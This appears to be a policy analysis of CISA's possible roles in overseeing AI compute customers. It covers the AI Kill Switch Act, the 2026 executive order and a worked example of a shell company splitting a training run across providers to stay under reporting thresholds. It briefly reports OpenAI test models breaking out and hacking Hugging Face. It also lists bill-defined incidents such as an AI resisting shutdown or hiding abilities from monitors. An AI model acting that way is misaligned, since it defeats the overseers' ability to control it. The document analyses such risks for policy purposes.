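*The Invisible Backbone*, published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, urges the president to add AI to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The new sector would cover companies that develop AI models, makers of specialised chips, platforms that deliver AI services, and the data centres where models run, so it would include compute providers.

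The report applies four conditions that CISA proposed in 2021 for recognising a sector, and finds that AI meets them all. The companies must provide a common function, losing it must do severe damage, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination with the government must help to fill that gap. A handful of companies build the models that many other industries use, so a flaw in one model could spread widely. Attackers can also harm AI systems in ways that have no close parallel elsewhere, such as by corrupting the data a model learns from. Data centres are already in danger, since Iran struck Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

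In 2024 the government declined to create sectors for two other candidates, space and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already so much a part of other sectors that a separate one made little sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that other agencies already regulated space systems, whereas nobody regulates AI on the scale its risks demand. But its report also stresses how deeply AI has spread into finance, energy and government, so officials could raise the same objection to an AI sector.

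The report leaves the choice of lead agency open. Jessica Maksimov, one of its writers, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its experience with eight existing sectors, and its work on problems that cross industries. She wanted an agency that could coordinate all the others.

Matt Hayden, the former DHS assistant secretary, expected a turf war. Every department has to agree on the lead agency before the president signs anything, and he recalled that the attempt to create a space sector had been as complicated as "trying to find an owner". Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center, thought CISA was well placed to lead, but he worried that the existing sectors work so differently that telling a new one to copy them would settle little. Even so, both men expect the government to treat the leading AI developers as critical infrastructure eventually.

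The report's most useful recommendation for overseeing compute customers is that Congress tell CISA to set up a task force to audit AI data centres. The auditors would examine physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, then work with companies on enforceable standards. They would learn how much capacity a site has and how its chips are connected, but would have no particular reason to examine customer records. The report mentions that Shenzhen University, which it describes as linked to the Chinese state, used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, but none of its recommendations deals with checking who rents the chips.

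Designation would also have a limited effect. The report recommends it partly to make AI companies report cyber incidents under CIRCIA, but CISA's draft rule already covers the largest cloud companies and probably most large AI developers. Congress would still have to make any standards enforceable.

### CISA's guidance on AI risks

Maksimov's argument depends on CISA being good at coordinating other agencies, and there is some direct evidence of how it did this for AI. President Biden's 2023 AI order required each sector's lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in that sector, with guidance from DHS and coordination by CISA. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the first 17 assessments, which covered all 16 sectors and one subsector.

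The agencies submitted the required assessments, and each identified uses of AI in its sector. But none measured risk by combining how much harm an event could do with how likely it was, so none could fully match its protective measures to the risks that most needed them. This was also true for the sectors that CISA leads.

GAO largely blamed the guidance, which omitted some necessary steps, although the agencies also had only 90 days. DHS and CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully explain how to identify risks and estimate their likelihood. CISA planned another update for that November. In December 2024, GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the remaining gaps, and DHS agreed. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and DHS expected to finish in March 2027.

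DHS attributes the delay to a government-wide review of infrastructure policy, which put related work on hold. Trump had also revoked the order that required the assessments. CISA can't be blamed for either, but the weak guidance came before both. The guidance was a single document on a new subject, written in a hurry, and it improved within months, so it shouldn't count for too much. It is still relevant to compute, because whoever sets a reporting threshold has to judge how likely a training run of a given size is to lead to harm, and how severe that harm could be.

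### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now in Congress would give CISA much stronger powers over AI companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have DHS, acting through CISA's director, require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. A company would be covered if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would update these definitions by rule every year.

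Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. An incident could be an AI system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage would also count.

After an incident, DHS could order the company to cut off users or shut the system down, but only after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If CISA's director did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. CISA could subpoena documents and testimony, and would have to verify that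 the company had complied, inspecting its sites if necessary. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

An overseer of compute customers would want most of these powers, but the bill directs them at companies that sell access to AI systems. A compute provider would be covered only if it also sold a powerful enough AI system, and its duties would apply to that system, not to the chips it rents out.

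The $100 million test could still involve CISA in monitoring rented computing power. To apply it, CISA would have to track cloud prices and find out how much computing power each developer had used, and the obvious way to check would be to look at the cloud providers' invoices. The subpoena power is not expressly limited to the companies the bill covers, so CISA could arguably demand those invoices. But these developers would be well-known companies with large revenues, while an overseer of cloud customers is more concerned with little-known ones.

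CISA would also have to work far faster than it has before. The bill allows 90 days for the first rules, while the proposal for the incident-reporting rule took almost 25 months. The bill does not expressly let CISA skip public comments.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. The bill has an awkward gap, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and so might not have covered the OpenAI breach, which began in an internal test.

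Weak identity checks can make an order of this kind cut off more people than it targets. In June 2026, a month before the bill, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until Commerce lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. These were users of a model, not renters of chips, but a compute provider that doesn't know who its customers are could also have to choose between serving people it should refuse and cutting off people it is allowed to serve. The episode also shows that Commerce can already interrupt some AI services without a new law.

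Other plans would build up Commerce instead of CISA. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would make Commerce's CAISI the government's main evaluator of advanced models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan cites CIRCIA as a warning about laws that depend on terms not yet defined.

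### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives CISA several tasks but little control over AI companies. The task CISA leads is the closest to its existing work. Within 30 days, it was to issue directives and guidance to better defend civilian agencies' networks, and to help small operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

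On tasks that involve AI developers, CISA works alongside stronger partners. It helps to design the classified tests of models' hacking ability, but the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to need special handling, after consulting CISA's director and others. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. CISA may therefore learn a good deal about a model that is nearly finished, but the order gives it no information about who is renting the clusters on which developers train the next ones.

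The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with CISA and others. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The White House had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit with CISA's own programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts thought the government had oversold the project but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

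### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, which dates from when Biden's order was still in force, comes nearest to proposing using CISA to collect information about AI development. It recommends that Congress give BIS an office to receive reports of dangerous abilities in AI models and pass them to the agencies that could respond. Developers would have to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and include the computing power used.

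CISA would lead the response to reports that AI models have hacking abilities. In the proposal's example, a company finds that its new model can break into computer systems without help. BIS passes the report to CISA, which confirms the result and arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find their own weak points. The office that receives the reports would cost an estimated $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At first, most would come from five to ten companies.

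The proposal recommends BIS for the office because BIS already received such reports, understood AI chips and knew the compute providers. It lists CISA as an alternative, citing CISA's experience sharing threat information across government and industry, and the fact that DHS deals with a wide range of dangers and can exempt its advisory groups from open-meeting rules.

BIS no longer receives those reports, but the November 2026 chip rule gives it more reason to deal with data centres.

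A developer that wants to hide will not report on itself, but other developers' reports could still help expose it if compute providers reported large orders to the same office. Most honest developers would then appear twice, once as a customer and once as the maker of a model. Investigators could start with the large orders that have no matching model.

### How TSA and CISA divided pipeline security

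The government has already tried giving one agency the power to enforce cybersecurity rules while CISA supplied technical help. On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, because criminals had broken into its business network and locked its files. They had used a stolen password for an old remote-access account that didn't require a second proof of identity.

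The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening air passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Before the cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines, and Colonial had put off a voluntary review of its cybersecurity. Colonial told the FBI about the attack, and the FBI brought in CISA. CISA's acting director told senators he did not think the company would have contacted his agency on its own.

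TSA was able to issue its first order within three weeks because the law lets it issue emergency security directives without asking for comments first. The order required about 100 of the most important pipeline operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any hour, compare their defences with TSA's guidelines, and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second order in July required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design. CISA advised TSA on the threats and technical countermeasures, while TSA kept the power to inspect and fine operators.

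The arrangement produced binding rules within weeks. The incident reports went to the agency best able to use them, and CISA did not have to punish anyone.

The second order worked badly at first. Operators complained that some of its detailed requirements suited office computers better than pipeline control equipment, where installing a patch or resetting a password can interrupt the flow of fuel, and many asked TSA to accept alternatives. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the order to specify the results it wanted and let operators propose how to achieve them. By then it had also lengthened the reporting deadline to 24 hours. It isn't clear how much of the problem came from CISA's advice and how much from the way TSA turned that advice into rules.

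TSA had too few people who could have caught the problem. In 2018, Congress's auditors found that TSA's pipeline security branch had at one point shrunk to a single employee. TSA hired more after the Colonial attack, but in 2023 the DHS inspector general still wanted it to track operators' compliance more closely. The directives were temporary, and TSA kept renewing them. It did not propose permanent rules until November 2024.

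So an enforcing agency needs enough expertise of its own to use an adviser well, and the companies need a chance to point out what won't work. TSA and CISA also had the advantage of being in the same department. If CISA advised Commerce, the two would answer to different secretaries, and only the White House could settle a serious disagreement.

### One training job and four possible roles

An invented case shows what each role would involve. In it, the law requires a compute provider to report any customer that buys 10^26 or more operations from it. A shell company registered in Delaware wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and buys half from each of two American providers. Neither provider has to report the company, because each sells it 6 × 10^25 operations, or 60% of the threshold.

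This estimate assumes that the law counts operations as Egan and Heim do. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so each half takes 6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 16.7 million chip-hours, which is roughly 7,700 chips running for 90 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each provider would earn about $33 million.

Existing and proposed rules would probably not cover the company. The November 2026 chip rule doesn't seem to cover chips that never left the United States. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't apply either, because the whole job costs about $67 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold, and the company has no revenue.

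| CISA's role | Who could notice the split | Who would pool the data | Who could demand records | Who could stop service | New law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | CISA | CISA | CISA | CISA, by order | Full powers over providers for CISA |
| Receiver and analyst of reports | CISA | CISA | CISA for missing reports, Commerce for the rest | Commerce, by order | A duty to report to CISA, and enforcement powers for Commerce |
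| Technical adviser | Commerce, with CISA's help | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, by order | Powers over domestic customers for Commerce |
| Voluntary convener | A provider, if it asks the right questions | Nobody | Nobody, unless another law applies | Either provider, by choice | None for meetings, but antitrust protection for comparing customers |

The first three rows depend on providers reporting smaller orders than the law in this example requires. A reporting limit of 5 × 10^25 would cover both halves, but the company could then divide the job among three providers, each with 4 × 10^25. With a limit of 10^25 it would need at least 13 providers, and few companies rent out large enough clusters. But the lower limit would also produce many more reports about ordinary customers. Congress could also require customers to declare their orders from other providers. A company that hid an order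 would then be breaking the law even if each of its orders was small.

As lead regulator, CISA would match the two reports by the company's name. If the company had used two shells, CISA would first have to find their common owner by demanding ownership papers and payment records from both providers. The training takes 90 days, but the staffing estimate allowed six months of work to investigate one hidden owner, so CISA would need the power to pause a rental while it investigated. Providers would want a quick appeal like the one in the Kill Switch Act. A pause halfway through training would still leave the company with a partly trained model, so providers would have to report an order before training began.

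Congress would have to write nearly all of this into a new law, including a clear exception to the privacy rules on customer records. CISA would take on the whole staffing problem and the risk that companies would stop confiding in it. If the hidden owner turned out to be Chinese, the case would probably also involve BIS.

If CISA only received and analysed reports, it would find the match in the same way and send it to Commerce, which would investigate the owner and decide whether to stop the rental. This suits CISA's experience of handling sensitive information from many companies, and competing providers would not have to show each other their customer lists. Unlike the agencies that receive CIRCIA reports, Commerce would need permission to use what it received to enforce rules. Because CISA would pass on the names, it would be less insulated from Commerce than NASA is from the FAA, and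 a provider fined by Commerce after a report to CISA might see little difference between the two agencies.

If CISA acted as an adviser, Commerce would collect the reports and CISA would help interpret them. If the company trained at both sites at once, the two clusters would have to exchange data regularly. If it used them one after the other, it would have to move a large, half-trained model from the first to the second. CISA's analysts could help define the network records that would reveal either pattern, and could check whether someone had taken over a genuine customer's account. Commerce might learn more about AI training itself from CAISI, which is part of Commerce, than from CISA.

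Under this arrangement, Commerce would need most of the new law, though it might first try the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Biden relied on for reports about AI models. Ball and Frazier explain that the act lets the government collect information from companies, and even inspect their books, to study the country's industrial base. They doubt that it would support compulsory vetting of AI models, and a permanent system of customer checks might face the same objection. CISA would need little more than an agreement with Commerce and lawful access to the records.

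CISA could convene the providers in a council under ANCHOR-CI and ask them to adopt the same questions for every large order. One question could be whether the customer was renting elsewhere for the same project. Each provider would ask separately, so they would not exchange customer lists. But the shell company could lie, and neither provider could easily find out. A provider that became suspicious could refuse the order, at a cost of $33 million, but a competitor could then accept it.

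To compare customers directly, providers would need protection from antitrust lawsuits that the 2015 information-sharing law does not give them. ArcaMax reports that a draft federal AI bill from June 2026 would extend that law through fiscal 2035, but an extension would not by itself add this protection. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a fallback for its early-warning system that could also work here. If Congress won't create a government office, an independent research organisation could hold the information, with antitrust protection for the companies that supply it. It could spot the two orders from the shell company, but it would still have to persuade one of the providers to turn the customer away.
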